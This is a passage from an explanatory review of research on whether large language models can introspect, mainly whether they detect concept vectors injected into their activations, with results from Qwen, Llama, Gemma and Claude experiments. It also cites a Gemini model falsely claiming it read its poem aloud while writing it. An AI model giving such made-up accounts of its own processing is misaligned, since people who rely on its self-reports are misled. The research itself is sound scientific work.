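Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B (2025) and Llama 3.1 405B (2024). At their best layers, Qwen reported an injection on 54% of trials with a usable answer, and Llama on 32%. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 trials, and Llama gave none in 50. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

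When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had noticed which concept was injected, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald also stopped some injections just before Qwen began its reply. Qwen still reported these injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less when they were in the later layers. The models therefore seem to detect that something has changed and then guess what it was, while the continuing injection pushes some guesses towards the right word. Lindsey's requirement that Claude name the concept may thus measure steering more than introspection.

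At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it was less likely to say this about another model, strong injections led it to say on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than either, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it can introspect to some degree.

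In one control, they replaced the model's "Ok" with an out-of-place word such as "Bread" before asking about injections, but injected nothing. Neither model ever mistook this for an injected thought. So a small oddity in the text is not enough to cause a false alarm in these larger models, though an obsessive prompt is a much bigger oddity.

### What would make a detector second-order?

Singh and colleagues use an imaginary rule to explain why accurate reports would not meet their second condition. The rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow larger than some threshold. Suppose their size, measured as the length of the vector, is normally around 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and an injection adds a vector of length 60 at right angles. By Pythagoras, the new length is

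√(100² + 60²) = 116.6

With a threshold of 110, the rule would catch 94% of injections and give false alarms on 2% of other trials. It would do much better than Claude Opus 4.1 and would have privileged access. But like the circuit that blanks a kitchen scale when the battery runs low, it would not be a view of the system's own mind.

Claude was not using this particular rule, because random vectors had to be larger than concept vectors before it detected them at all, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. But it could still have been relying on a more selective alarm. Singh and colleagues compare second-order computation to a computer program that can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory, whereas an ordinary program only uses those values. They admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation in a language model, and that telling injections from obsessive prompts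 would not count as one. A model that fails to tell them apart might still perform second-order computation, because it might represent its own state correctly without identifying its cause.

Better evidence would show that some feature of the activations represents "my processing is abnormal". Such a feature should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and other processes should use it, for example to make the model hedge its answers. Researchers should also be able to separate it from simpler cues, such as the size of the activations, by making activations large without an intervention and by intervening without making them large.

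*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, provides some evidence of this kind. It traces detection in Gemma 3 27B to two stages. Soon after the injection, "evidence carrier" features respond to the change, with different features responding to different concepts. In later layers, they suppress a common set of "gate" features that normally make Gemma answer no. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in still later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

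Detection also involves more than a push towards "yes" along a single direction. The researchers subtracted one easily detected concept vector from another and injected both the result and its exact opposite. For 23% of the pairs, both injections led to detection, which could not happen if detection depended only on a single direction.

The ability to detect injected changes seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. After it, the model detected 11% of weak injections and gave no false alarms. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, it detected 64%, with false alarms on 7% of trials without an injection. A model's denials may therefore reflect a learned reluctance to claim inner states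 more than a lack of information. Similarly, a monkey that never declines a test may still know when it is likely to be wrong.

This mechanism is much more complex than a size threshold, but it could still be an elaborate anomaly detector. Singh and colleagues cite the study as a first step towards the evidence they want. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that anomaly detection is not an alternative to introspection. On this view, detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the report is grounded and internal and does not just translate the change into an answer. The two sides could therefore agree on exactly how Gemma detects an injection and still disagree about whether it is introspecting.

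Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found much less ability in eight open models released in 2024 and 2025. He altered their activations while they worked on ordinary test questions, for example by scaling them or adding noise, and asked whether anything had changed. The models' answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, which is chance. But simple classifiers detected the alterations from the activations with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. Qwen2.5-7B (2024) reported one kind of alteration almost perfectly after being fine-tuned to do so. The eight models are smaller than those in the successful experiments, and most of the alterations did not represent a concept, so the results do not contradict Lindsey's.

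Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer when asked whether its activations had changed. But it stated lower confidence in that answer when they had, and its confidence separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.65. A model's measured ability to report on itself therefore depends on which report the researcher uses, as it did for people who could bet on their answers better than they could state their confidence.

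### Lightweight definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a more lenient definition that does not require privileged access. They count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

Comșa and Shanahan discuss two self-reports by Gemini models. In the first, Gemini Pro 1.5 (2024) wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times. It could not have done this, so Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating how people talk about writing. In the second, Gemini Pro 1.0 (2023) wrote a sentence about elephants and used it to judge whether its temperature setting was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote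 that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". This counts as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the judgement, even though Gemini was not always right.

Anyone who read the sentence could have made the same judgement, so the judgement fails Lindsey's internality criterion and the critics' test of privileged access. Comșa and Shanahan point out that their definition matches one family of theories about human introspection, which includes Carruthers's one-system view. Singh and colleagues accept that this kind of introspection is easier to achieve, and say their critique is about a dedicated ability to inspect hidden states.

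Even the lightweight definition of introspection requires more than accuracy. In Ji-An's task, the sentence could have caused both the activations and the model's prediction without either affecting the other. The prediction would then be accurate but not introspective under any of these definitions.

Researchers who study animals have considered a definition between these extremes. François Kammerer and Keith Frankish define introspection as a process by which a system represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Englund and Beran, in *Studies of Primate Metacognition*, argue that primates respond to their current mental states and use them for control, but that nobody can tell whether the animals represent those states as mental states. They think some of the best evidence comes from a study of self-control, in which food piled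 up for as long as a chimpanzee left it alone. Three of four chimpanzees played with toys more when they could reach the food, as if they knew they might give in. They could also have turned to the toys because food within reach is harder to ignore.

Language models present nearly the opposite difficulty. Researchers can look for the representation directly, but they have little evidence that a model uses its detection of an injection for anything except answering the question. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa trained models to detect steering. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* reports that they found the ability to detect steering was separate from the ability to resist it.
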